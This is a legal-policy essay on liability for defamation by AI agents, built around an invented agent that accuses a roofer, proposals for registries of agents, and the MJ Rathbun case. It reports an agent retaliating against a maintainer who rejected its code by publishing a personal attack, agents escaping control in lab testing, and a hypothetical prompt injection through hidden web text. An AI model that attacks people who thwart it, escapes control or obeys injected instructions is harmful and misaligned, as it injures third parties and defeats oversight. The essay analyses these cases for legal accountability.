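*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) compares a model that generates false accusations to a defectively designed product. Courts often judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness. Ayres and Balkin would require designers to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test and update the system, and warn users. If one company trains a model, another adapts it, and a third sells access, each company's duty would depend on its role.

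Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, argues that negligence is a better liability standard for developers of AI models than the alternatives, because it is flexible and gives more weight to the benefits that risky activities bring to others. A plaintiff does not have to choose one theory at the start. Florida, for example, claimed both negligence and strict liability when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026 (PPC Land, 2026).

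Either theory could make models less useful. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that an AI company probably can't tell reliably whether an answer concerns a public official or a private person. Precautions meant to protect people like Marsh might also soften models' answers about officials. That is a good reason to require vendors to take reasonable precautions rather than make them pay for every false sentence.

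### An outsider who planted the instructions

The session log might instead show that harborwatch had opened a web page with hidden text telling any AI agent to post a warning about Marsh, an attack called prompt injection. If a rival roofer planted the text, he would be the easiest candidate to hold responsible under existing law, since he wanted the accusation published, probably knew it was false, and used the agent much as he might have used an unwitting messenger.

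Marsh would then have to start again with a new subpoena, because the log shows the page's address and when the agent read it, but not who put the text there. The site's records may also have expired. She would have spent months identifying an operator who was himself a target of the attack.

Hyperdimensional asks whether a user should bear the loss when an attack he could not have foreseen harms someone else. The answer depends largely on what precautions were taken. Prompt injection is a well-known risk, so an operator who lets an agent read strangers' pages and publish without review may still be negligent. A developer whose software has no defence against such attacks may be negligent too.

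A court should not accept this explanation too quickly, because an operator who wanted to defame Marsh could have planted the text himself. It would help to know who created the page, whether anyone else had a motive, and whether other agents that read it reacted the same way.

### Fault when nobody read the post

In a defamation suit, Marsh generally has to prove only carelessness, and she can look for it in how the operator set up the agent. A mayor would have to prove actual malice, which depends on what the speaker knew or recklessly disregarded. If nobody read the post, nobody had a belief about whether it was true, so an operator could be safer by not reading what his agent wrote about officials.

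Ayres and Balkin propose two ways around this. The law can presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or courts can apply an objective standard and judge whether the people who designed or used the program behaved reasonably, regardless of what anyone intended. In their view, courts consider a speaker's actual state of mind to avoid frightening people out of lawful speech, a concern that doesn't apply to software. They also argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

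When a person publishes a model's output, Ayres and Balkin would mostly apply ordinary defamation law. Someone who designs a prompt to produce damaging claims about a public figure, whether or not the claims are true, would have actual malice. Other users would have to take reasonable steps to check what they publish, because models are known to invent facts. Harborwatch's operator delegated both the writing and the decision to publish. The natural extension of Ayres and Balkin's approach is that a court should judge the operator's decision to delegate.

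The argument that software can't be frightened is less convincing once liability reaches its operator, who can be. Someone who runs an agent that reports on the city council might switch it off if one careless error could get him sued, and the actual malice rule exists to prevent that kind of self-censorship. Applying a reasonableness test to him because he used software would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

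Ayres and Balkin also acknowledge that models may eventually become reliable enough for users to trust them without checking. A victim might then find that nobody was careless.

Gervais and Nay, as summarised by the law firm Jones Walker, argue instead that courts have always inferred intent from conduct rather than by looking inside anyone's mind, and that they attribute intent even to corporations, which have no minds. On that view, a judge might treat harborwatch as knowing that a claim was false if it had read the correction a minute before posting. Grimmelmann, in *The Defamation Machine*, thinks that whether an AI can have knowledge is a deep philosophical problem, but adds that lawyers need not adopt the philosophers' answers. Even if a court decided that the agent "knew", it would need a further reason to attribute that knowledge to an operator who had never seen the correction.

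A narrower approach would look at what the operator knew about the agent. If people had told him that harborwatch invented accusations and he left it running unchanged, a court could reasonably call that reckless, even though he never read the post about the mayor. If he left that post up after receiving evidence that it was false, that would also be his decision. This approach would protect some operators who deliberately ignore their agents, but it would judge operators on choices they had made.

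### Who could have prevented the harm, and who can pay

Kolt (2026) warns in *Governing AI Agents* against applying agency law mechanically. A principal's liability usually depends partly on control, so an operator could reduce its liability by controlling its agent less. Kolt suggests asking instead how well each party could have prevented the harm and what resources it has to repair it. The answers depend on facts such as who had the safety test results, who could change the agent's design, and who has money.

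Kolt finds other parts of agency law more useful. A principal can be liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising an agent, and a similar rule could apply to the people and companies behind AI agents. The existing rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits software whose behaviour is hard to predict.

In Marsh's case, the operator could easily have prevented the post but may not be able to pay for the damage, while the vendor can pay but had never heard of her. Applying Kolt's second question would tend to favour suing the vendor every time, since it is usually the richest party, and vendors could end up paying for harm caused by their most careless customers. Removing the foreseeability limit as well would bring the rule close to strict liability. It seems better to base liability on who could prevent the harm, and insurance requirements on who could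 pay for it.

Under California's Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may offer evidence that someone else was at fault. Harborwatch's operator therefore can't blame the agent, but he and the vendor can still blame each other.

When defendants blame one another, the rules for dividing fault can matter as much as the finding of fault. Suppose Marsh loses $100,000, and a jury puts 90% of the fault on a bankrupt operator and 10% on the software developer. Under proportionate liability, she can collect $10,000 from the developer. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $100,000 from the developer. In the few states that still follow contributory negligence, she could collect nothing if the jury found her even 1% at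 fault.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in two of four invented cases and divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. After learning that an AI cannot legally be at fault, the participants divided the fault again. In the first round, 36% gave the AI some of the blame. In the second, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted it.

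Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, so that victims lose less when blame is shifted. The wide range makes the size of the effect uncertain, and none of the four cases involved defamation. Still, the experiment gives Marsh a reason to show the jury exactly what the operator and each company did, so that jurors assign less blame to the machine.

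### When the vendor is also the operator

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was both the agent's vendor and its operator, so it had no customer to blame. The state did not have to identify the main defendant before arguing what the company had done wrong.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it was testing, used an environment with known weaknesses, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The state is suing for public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public, and for unfair competition. The case rests on the company's choices and statements, so the state does not need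 to prove what any agent intended.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the practices he considers risky. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. That may be relevant to what a reasonable lab would do, but a problem common to the whole industry is also easier to foresee.

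The state still had trouble getting evidence. According to the California Attorney General's office, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has engaged constructively with the office. Marsh would have far less leverage than a state if she needed a vendor's internal safety tests. The complaint also names "DOES 1-100" in addition to the two OpenAI entities, which leaves room to add defendants later.

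### An operator nobody can reach

Sometimes the operator is dead, abroad, penniless or impossible to find. Suppose harborwatch's operator died in January, his card kept paying the bills, and the agent accused Marsh in March. He cannot correct the post in response to a letter or answer a judge's questions about his instructions.

Identifying him would still help. The vendor could close his account, the host could shut down the server, and the forum could look for other accounts he had set up. If all forty belong to him, stopping the agent would protect other people besides Marsh. If he has died, his executor might agree to a correction. Marsh might also have a claim against his estate for his carelessness in setting up the agent, though state laws differ on which claims survive a death. If he is alive but abroad, knowing his name would let her ask a court there for help or look for property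 he owns in the United States.

If Marsh knew that he could not pay, she would also know to examine the developer and the vendor before their records expire. His inability to pay would not make either of them liable, and if they had acted reasonably, she might recover nothing.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) describes three ways to pay for the harm agents cause: the human "sponsor" bears full liability, every agent carries insurance, or the agent posts cryptocurrency as collateral. It recommends starting with sponsors and moving gradually towards the other two. It also objects that sponsors would control agents tightly to limit their own liability, but Marsh would see that as an advantage. Insurance could pay her even after the operator's death, if someone had made sure he bought it. Collateral would be available immediately but might not cover the damage.

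Participants in a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) favoured deciding in advance who is responsible for each stage of an agent's lifecycle, for example through strict liability. Marsh could then sue a company that still exists, without having to prove which of several parties had been careless. But the participants expected that platforms facing liability would restrict what agents can do and require strict identification, which would make it harder for other users to run harmless agents anonymously.

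## Registries that hold an operator's name until it is needed

Much of Helen Marsh's trouble comes from having to look for the operator's name after the harm. Connection logs expire while she goes from the forum to the host, and she cannot tell from the post which model vendor to ask. Several proposals would have operators give their names to someone in advance. In an identity escrow, a third party holds the name and releases it only on set conditions.

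The design closest to a Doe subpoena came out of a workshop on 8 and 9 August 2026, where 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies discussed how to hold agents to account. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) published it later that month. Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, hosted the workshop with the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit where Hendrycks and Wu work.

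### Harborwatch with an identifier

Suppose harborwatch's operator registers it before it opens any accounts. A private registry records him as its principal, the legal person it acts for. The registry then issues a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, a code which shows that somebody is answerable for the agent without showing who. It also stores an agent profile with the model the agent runs on, the company that supplied it, what the operator has authorised the agent to do, and the operator's identity. A neutral escrow can hold the sensitive parts of the profile.

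When harborwatch joins the forum, it presents its code. The forum can ignore the code, ask the registry only whether it is genuine, or ask for parts of the profile. A small forum would probably do no more than check that the code is genuine, while a bank might want to know the principal before letting an agent move a large sum. Hadfield and colleagues compare the code to a licence plate, which means little to other drivers but lets someone with access to the register find the owner.

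Then harborwatch accuses Marsh, who copies the code from its forum page and sends a request to the registry. The escrow discloses some or all of the operator's data "in response to due process of law, if an agent's actions caused harm".

With a registry, Marsh would need one subpoena instead of a chain of them. Under the earlier assumptions, an order reaches the first company on day 48, and a reseller two steps further on receives its order on day 146. If the first order went to the registry instead, and the operator had 30 days to object but didn't, she could have his name by about day 80. She would not need the minute of a login, a port number, or a surviving connection log.

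The profile might help her even if the name stayed sealed. It identifies the model, so she would know which vendor to ask to preserve the session logs, and the forum would not have to plant a canary to find out. (An agent that uses models from several vendors would need a profile listing all of them.)

In identity standards, "pairwise" normally means that each website receives a different code for the same user, so two sites cannot compare their records and discover that they have a user in common. Real licence plates give no such protection. It helps an operator who buys plumbing parts on one site and criticises the town council on another, but it also means that Marsh and a plumber defamed elsewhere could learn only from the registry that the same person was behind both posts.

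A registry also has to verify that it has recorded the right person. Hadfield and colleagues describe the agent as registering and attaching itself to a principal. Harborwatch opens its own accounts, so it could enter a wrong or stolen name. The registry would need to confirm the registration directly with the operator, much as a bank verifies a new customer's identity.

### What "due process of law" would have to mean

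Hadfield and colleagues do not define the phrase. Elsewhere they write that outsiders could trace an agent "by sending requests to the registry as necessary", which sounds much looser. If the registry's staff decided what was necessary, a business might be able to unmask a truthful critic by emailing them a persuasive request.

The person asking for a name should have to show a legal wrong, because harm is not a good enough test for release either. A roofer may lose every customer over an accurate post that calls his work dangerous, but the post gives him no legal claim.

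Hadfield and colleagues say that the system needs no new legislation and could begin with voluntary adoption. In that case, due process would presumably mean an ordinary subpoena to the registry, like those Comcast receives now. The right-hand column below is inferred from Doe practice and is not part of their proposal.

| Open question | Doe practice | Inferred rule for a registry |
|---|---|---|
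| Who may ask? | Usually someone who has sued the unknown person | A named person with a legal claim, through a court. Government agencies would also need a judge's approval |
| What must they prove? | Varies from a good faith accusation to evidence plus balancing | For speech, sworn evidence on everything within the victim's control. For intrusion or spam, proof of the act and of the code behind it |
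| Does the operator hear first? | Often, but the federal rules do not guarantee it | Yes, at a contact address the registry has checked, with 30 days to object through a lawyer |
| How long do records last? | From days to years, as each company chooses | The name, until three years after the code's last use. Records of who looked up the code, a few weeks |

In speech cases, the second rule requires evidence, as the *Dendrite* line of cases does. A victim with less proof could get milder help. For example, the registry could confirm that harborwatch's forty accounts belong to one operator, so that the forum could deal with them together without learning his name.

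The rule about government agencies is the hardest to guarantee. The Department of Homeland Security has demanded the names of ICE's critics from one company at a time, and some of those companies resisted. A registry would give the department a single place to ask about every registered agent that posts about immigration raids. This protection would need a statute, because a private registry's terms of service cannot exempt it from a grand jury subpoena. Without a statute, the registry's best defence is to hold as little information as possible.

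A registry could improve most on existing practice in how it notifies the operator. Unlike the forum, a registry that checked the operator's identity would have an address or phone number that the agent doesn't control.

Three years is long enough for most defamation and copyright claims, and far longer than internet providers keep their address logs. The record of look-ups should be kept for a much shorter time because it shows where the agent has been. Hadfield and colleagues raise a similar worry, comparing agent IDs to a passport, which links its holder to the places they have visited.

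The registered name might still be the wrong one. Operators can copy an agent in seconds, and a copy could carry the original's identifier. Hadfield and colleagues therefore want identifiers to record how agents split and merge, whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. A dishonest operator could also pay a stranger to register in his place. A court should treat the registered name as it treats an internet subscriber's, as a strong lead, and still require the plaintiff to connect the named person to the act.

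### Agent IDs, registered agents and companies run by AIs

A year earlier, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which had Hadfield as one of its senior authors, had described most of the same parts. Identity binding, in that paper, means checking someone's legal identity and then linking it to an agent or to its actions. The paper separates this from an agent ID, an idea developed in the 2024 paper *IDs for AI Systems*. An agent ID is a unique code for one instance of an agent, meaning one running copy with its own user, history and tools. Two customers of the same agent service would therefore have different codes.

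An ID could also connect an agent to the sub-agents it starts and link incidents on several platforms. It would be more useful to Marsh and the plumber than a pairwise code, but worse for an operator who wants to keep parts of his life separate.

Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the operator's identity. Like the August proposal, their design doesn't settle who may request it or under what conditions, which they list as research questions. They are more doubtful, though, that identity binding suits every use of agents, because losing anonymity, or just fearing the loss, can endanger people and deter whistle-blowers.

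*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes legal protections as an incentive for operators to join voluntarily, much as company registration gives owners limited liability. The basic tier assigns an agent a unique identifier. The standard tier adds defined attributes and the legal protections. The full tier also requires a surety bond, which pays out if the agent causes a loss, and a contract governing disputes that both people and software can read. The bond would matter to Marsh if the operator had died or had no money.

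Werbach would build the registry on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Entries are very hard to delete, which suits ownership records but conflicts with any rule that names should expire. If the ledger held operators' names, even encrypted, a stolen key could expose them permanently. Putting only the codes on the ledger would be safer.

Arbel and colleagues propose a registry of algorithmic corporations, which are companies that AIs run and people own. It would record each company's owners and a public key, a number that lets anyone check a digital signature. An agent would sign its credential with the matching private key, and the other party could verify it in a fraction of a second, much as a browser verifies a website. The registry could also publish limits on an agent's authority. If an agent could commit its company to no more than $10,000, a larger deal would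 fail the check.

Arbel and colleagues are less consistent about the owner's name. They compare the way businesses would check credentials to a card payment, where the shop sees a valid card and the bank keeps the customer's name private unless legal process compels disclosure. But their rules for forming such a company require that its owners be disclosed and that changes of ownership be publicly recorded, as with land. If the public can search that record, anyone could find the owner of harborwatch's company without a court order. The ownership record would have to be sealed to work as an escrow.

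The name might also be less useful to Marsh than she hoped. Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability by default, so an operator could put $500 into the company and risk little more. They note that existing doctrines let courts hold owners directly liable in some cases, such as when an owner personally did something wrong. Werbach's bond is a simpler solution to this problem.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

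S. 5051, the AI AGENT Act, is mainly a competition bill. It would require large platforms to give users' chosen agents access through a special interface, on the same terms as the users. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes this interface as a separate "door" for agents, where a platform can check security and revoke access.

Accounts of the bill's registry differ. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), a press release from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes an "FTC registry for trusted AI agents", which the federal consumer-protection agency would run. According to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*, the list would cover software providers and help people "establish human ownership" of agents.

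The June 2026 discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would register providers rather than individual agents. Section 3(d) requires a "custodial user agent provider" to register before any of its agents uses the interface. A provider is anyone who operates or offers such agents, including a user who runs one only for himself. The customer of an agent company would not have to register. Davis Wright Tremaine also describes a registry of providers in the bill Warner introduced in July.

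The draft would not cover harborwatch's operator on Marsh's local forum, even though he runs his own agent. It applies only to platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States, and the forum is far smaller. Even on a large platform, harborwatch could try to log in as a person would. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the draft does not address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user.

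The draft does little for someone in Marsh's position. An agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions, but these would be for its user, who could have them deleted. The agent would have to avoid foreseeable harm to that user but would have no such duty to outsiders. Users, large platforms and agents could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives an outside victim no way to do so. The draft also sets no rule for releasing a customer's name, so Marsh would still have to subpoena the provider.

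One provision could eventually help Marsh, because she owns a business. The FTC would lead a group of agencies in developing proposals to keep agents' fraud, misuse or mistakes from harming businesses and the government.

| Design | What it registers | Is joining compulsory? | How a victim reaches the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | An agent, tied to its principal | No | Through the registry or escrow, after "due process of law" |
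| Chan and colleagues | A running copy of an agent, which may be linked to a legal identity | Platforms might require it | Possibly through an intermediary, on conditions left open |
| Werbach | An agent, in three tiers | No, but joining brings legal protections | Through an identifier that makes the agent visible to the legal system |
| Arbel and colleagues | A company run by AIs, and its owners | Eventually | By legal process, or from a public ownership record |
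| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | A provider, including someone who runs an agent for himself | Only to use large platforms' interfaces | By an ordinary subpoena to the provider |

Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, and it went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The committee's agenda for its 5 August session listed five other bills (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). There appears to have been no further action as of early December 2026, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first.

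The technical standards are also unfinished. The draft would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days after enactment to identify open protocols for verifying an agent's identity and registration, or to publish model standards if none exist. An analysis of the draft in Tech Policy Press found that the privacy and security conditions for agents' access were not yet in place. Hadfield and colleagues called work on agent infrastructure "early-stage" in August, but they think existing and proposed standards already support the main functions their registry needs. A small forum can't yet rely on a shared system that uses these standards.

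### Registering everyone or tracing after harm

A registry costs money for every operator, including the great majority who will never harm anyone, while a Doe subpoena costs nothing until someone complains. Suppose registration costs $5 per operator per year and saves $5,000 in legal work each time a victim needs a name. The registry then breaks even if one operator in a thousand causes such a case each year. If half of the harmful operators never register, the rate has to be two in a thousand. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that whether a registry is worth its cost depends heavily on the rate of harm, which nobody has measured well.

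Marsh would benefit from a registry more than most of a registered agent's business partners would. A company can refuse to deal with an agent until it sees a credential, but Marsh never chose to deal with harborwatch, so she had no chance to refuse. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary registration will not be enough, because market pressure does not protect strangers. They add that some agents will lie about their credentials and some businesses will prefer not to check. They would therefore require agents to register and businesses to verify them, perhaps making a business that failed to verify an agent jointly liable for the harm.

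A registration mandate would still miss many of the worst operators. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models by less than a year. People can run and modify these models without oversight from the company that made them, so someone who wanted to ruin Marsh could run one at home and skip registration.

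The forum could refuse unregistered agents, but it would first have to recognise them. If it can't, it has to ask everyone to prove they are human, a burden that Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge. That would be a lot to ask of a small forum's members to make a few careless operators easier to find.

Most operators who register will be honest people who sometimes make mistakes. A registry is therefore a poor defence against criminals, but it could still be useful. Harborwatch's operator gave a careless instruction and had no reason to hide. A registry would have reached him quickly, and he might have corrected the post before Marsh lost any work.

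Registration could also create false confidence. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act would let the FTC accept registration by self-attestation, followed by an evaluation within 180 days, so a dishonest provider might look approved for months.

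The risk of a breach is the strongest argument for tracing operators after harm instead of registering them in advance. Operators' names are now scattered among hosts, vendors and payment companies, so a thief who robs one of them gets only part of the information. A thief who broke into a central registry could learn who runs which agent. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked records of an agent's activity could help attackers pick valuable targets and plant malicious instructions on sites the agent often visits. For someone who criticises a violent government, a leak could be far worse than a mistaken court order, because no judge would have considered the danger first.

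The registry could reduce this risk by holding no operators' names. Each code would point to the company that already bills the operator, such as his host or model vendor. Marsh would learn from the registry where to send her subpoena, and that company would notify its customer and wait for objections, as it does now. A thief who copied the registry would get only codes and company names. This version would still save most of the time, because Marsh's main problem was finding the right company. It would fail if the company's customer details were false, and the company would have to keep its record of the code for as long as victims could sue.

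### Whether the law can require registration

Private companies can demand identifiers because the First Amendment restrains only the government. The AI AGENT Act would make registration a condition of using a special interface, which is easier to defend than a ban on unregistered speech. A general mandate like the one Arbel and colleagues propose would be much harder to justify.

*Talley* and *McIntyre* concerned names that every reader of a leaflet would see. The nearest case about a name held until it is needed is *Doe v. Shurtleff* (2010), in which the Tenth Circuit upheld a Utah law requiring registered sex offenders to give the state their online usernames. Doe argued that the law destroyed his right to speak anonymously. The court found that the law applied regardless of what he said, so the state had to show only that the law served an important interest without burdening much more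 speech than necessary.

Restrictions on access were central to that result. Utah had narrowed the law after a trial judge first ruled against it. The Tenth Circuit read the new version as letting officials identify the person behind a username only to investigate certain crimes, and as not letting them publish what they found. Any identification would also normally come after Doe had spoken. An escrow that opens only after a specific accusation has the same features.

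The comparison is weaker on who has to register. Utah's law applied to people convicted of serious crimes, while an agent mandate would apply to everyone who runs an agent. A state would have to explain why tracing operators after harm occurs is not enough. In *Doe v. Harris* (2014), the Ninth Circuit kept a similar California law on hold even though it applied to convicted offenders, partly because it had too few safeguards against public release of their usernames.

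Kentucky's real-name law for registered offenders goes further than Utah's, because every reader can see the names. The Sixth Circuit recently lifted the order blocking it because the challenger had not made a complete case against the law as a whole, so the ruling is weak support for real-name rules in general. But it would help a state defend a broad agent registry, since anyone challenging the whole registry would have to consider how it applied to shopping, trading and spam as well as to political posts. An operator with one agent that argues about a school tax could avoid much of that work by challenging the registry law only as it applied to him.

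He would probably rely on *Watchtower Bible and Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002), in which Jehovah's Witnesses challenged a rule requiring a permit from the mayor's office to promote a cause door to door. The permit was free, but the Supreme Court struck the rule down as applied to religious and political visits, partly because it made people identify themselves to the government before speaking to their neighbours. The Court suggested that a rule limited to commercial activity and fundraising might have been easier to justify.

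A legislature that wanted a registration mandate to survive would therefore do best to limit it to agents that make purchases or send advertisements in bulk. Harborwatch does neither, so the mandate would not cover it, and the registry would help Marsh only if Harborwatch's operator had registered voluntarily.

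## The MJ Rathbun account as a test case

In February 2026, a real agent called MJ Rathbun caused much the same trouble as the invented Harborwatch. It published a long attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Nobody appears to have sued, but enough of the story is public to work out how a Doe suit might have gone.

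### From a rejected change to a public attack

On 10 February the agent, using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, opened a pull request meant to make matplotlib slightly faster. The first version replaced all 52 uses of one function and failed the project's automated checks, according to *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's blog. A second version changed only three files. Shambaugh closed the pull request because matplotlib requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners to learn on. They later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having, whoever wrote the code.

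The agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and published a 1,100-word post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In it, the agent accused him of prejudice and attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition. The agent then listed the steps of its "Counterattack" in a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). The steps included linking to the first post from the closed request. One of the lessons it drew was "Research is weaponizable". It later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online.

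Shambaugh collected the account's public activity data from GitHub. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack appeared eight hours in.

Shambaugh replied on his blog and asked whoever ran the agent to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. He later asked anyone claiming to run the agent to prove it by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A court could use this method to confirm that a lawyer's anonymous client controls an account.

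About six days after the attack, the operator posted a statement on the agent's blog, describing the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for AI agents, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's personal data. The operator had given it its own accounts and switched between models from several vendors so that no company could see everything it did. They had also told it to blog often. When the agent reported someone's comment, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

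The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it only to "act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their apology, which begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". They did not explain why they had kept the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and the GitHub account then became inactive.

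As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no lawsuit, subpoena or confirmed identification. People still cite the case, and Matias (2026) linked to Shambaugh's post on 14 November when asking for examples of agents used for harassment. A suit would have few precedents to draw on. *Defamation in the AI Age*, a guide from the law firm Haynes Boone, identifies only a handful of reported cases alleging defamation by AI, most of them settled or unfinished.

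### Three explanations for the post

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent.

His evidence for the first explanation includes the agent's speed. It researched him and wrote two posts of about 1,000 words each faster than he thinks a person could have. The operator's statement also differs from the agent's posts. It has spelling mistakes, and its apostrophes are curly where the agent's are straight. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a troll.

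However, the operator could have sent the agent instructions at any time during the 59 hours, and nobody can check their statement. Someone also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story spreading, which might suggest a motive, though Shambaugh thinks opportunists were more likely responsible. For the third explanation, he cites a Tsinghua University study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of its activity.

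Most of this evidence counts against a human having typed the posts. It is much weaker evidence of whether the agent acted alone or followed a one-line order, because an order takes seconds to send and leaves no trace on GitHub. The 75% figure depends heavily on the operator's statement on this question, and that statement is unclear. Shambaugh quotes the operator as writing "I did tell it what to say or how to respond" between two denials. The operator probably left out a "not", but a plaintiff's lawyer would want to ask about the sentence.

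The 75% also covers two possibilities. OpenClaw agents have a personality file in plain English, which both the operator and the agent can edit. This agent's file called it a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down". The operator claims not to know when that line appeared. The operator may have written the combative lines, or the agent may have added them over time.

Shambaugh argues that the exact explanation of the account's behaviour matters less than people think, because personalised harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. He is right about the danger to future targets, but a court would need the explanation to decide what the operator did wrong.

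### The companies Shambaugh could subpoena

Shambaugh works in Denver, according to WTOP's *Are you ready for AI to defame you online?*, so Colorado would be a natural place to sue. His first subpoena would go to GitHub.

| Record holder | What it could supply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Email address, registration IP address, and IP addresses at stated times | Probably no billing record if the account was free |
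| Email company | Its own login records | The agent may have opened the email account |
| X | Details of the account linked to Moltbook | Moltbook accepted unverified X accounts |
| Host | Customer's name and payment record | There may not be one |
| Internet provider | Subscriber's name | The address log has probably expired |
| Model vendors | Customer's name, payment record and perhaps session logs | Outsiders don't know which vendors to ask |

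GitHub hosted both the blog and the account, so one subpoena could cover the attack, the apology and the operator's statement. Shambaugh could use the agent's public activity record to specify the minute for which he wants an IP address. The best choice is probably the minute the statement went up, because a person seems to have written it in a word processor and may have uploaded it from their own computer, whereas the attack was published from the agent's machine. An internet provider that keeps its logs for 180 days would have deleted its record of which subscriber had that address in mid-August.

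The operator mentioned a virtual machine but not where it ran. If it ran on a computer at home, there was no hosting company, and GitHub's records would lead directly to the household's internet provider unless the operator used a VPN. If it ran on a rented server, the hosting company may still have the customer's billing details.

Using several vendors may have protected the operator less than they hoped. Any vendor with a paid account could supply a name, so each extra vendor was one more company with billing details. (Many operators will spread their records in this way without meaning to hide, since Arbel and colleagues note that a "single" agent is often already a group of instances running on different models.)

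Switching vendors spread the evidence of what happened across different vendors' logs. The agent read its personality file at the start of each session, so a vendor's logs would probably include the file as it stood that day. Logs from several days could show when "Don't stand down" appeared in the file, and perhaps whether the operator ordered the attack. But some OpenClaw agents use models that run on the owner's machine, which would leave no vendor log.

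Federal limits on disclosing the contents of communications would make it hard for Shambaugh to get the text of those sessions with a civil subpoena. ComplexDiscovery, a site that covers legal evidence, adds that large-scale preservation orders for AI logs seem so far to have worked only against vendors that were parties to the lawsuit. A vendor in Shambaugh's case would not be a party, though an order about one customer would be far smaller.

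He would also be short of time. Colorado allows one year for libel claims, so his would expire around 11 February 2027. If he sued in early December 2026 in a court that refuses to add a defendant's real name after the deadline, he would have less than ten weeks to find that name. In Helen Marsh's timeline, getting the name took about fourteen weeks from filing, with nobody objecting.

### Whether the post was defamatory

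Defamation requires a false statement of fact. The two posts contain several kinds of claim.

| Claim | Fact or opinion | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh closed the request because it came from an AI agent, not because the code was bad | Fact | Largely true |
| He hid other bots' comments | Fact | A court could check it, but it is hardly damaging |
| His own 25% speed-up got in, while he refused the agent's 36% (second post) | Fact, implying hypocrisy | Misleading about whose work the 36% was |
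| He felt threatened and was protecting his "little fiefdom" | Probably opinion | Speculation about his motives |
| He acted out of prejudice | Probably opinion | A judgement on a decision the post describes |
| Details that Shambaugh calls hallucinated | Fact, if specific enough | His posts do not list them |

Shambaugh's biggest difficulty is that the agent's main factual claim is close to the truth. He closed the request because an agent had submitted it. The agent left out his reasons for doing so, and a plaintiff can sometimes sue over a misleading omission. But the damaging implication, that he acted out of prejudice, is again a judgement about his motives.

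The comparison of speed-ups is more clearly unfair. The agent's pull request, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, took the 36% figure from tests described in matplotlib's list of open tasks. Shambaugh had found the improvement and run those tests himself. The comparison might make readers think less of him for refusing work better than his own, but it seems a small falsehood to base a lawsuit on.

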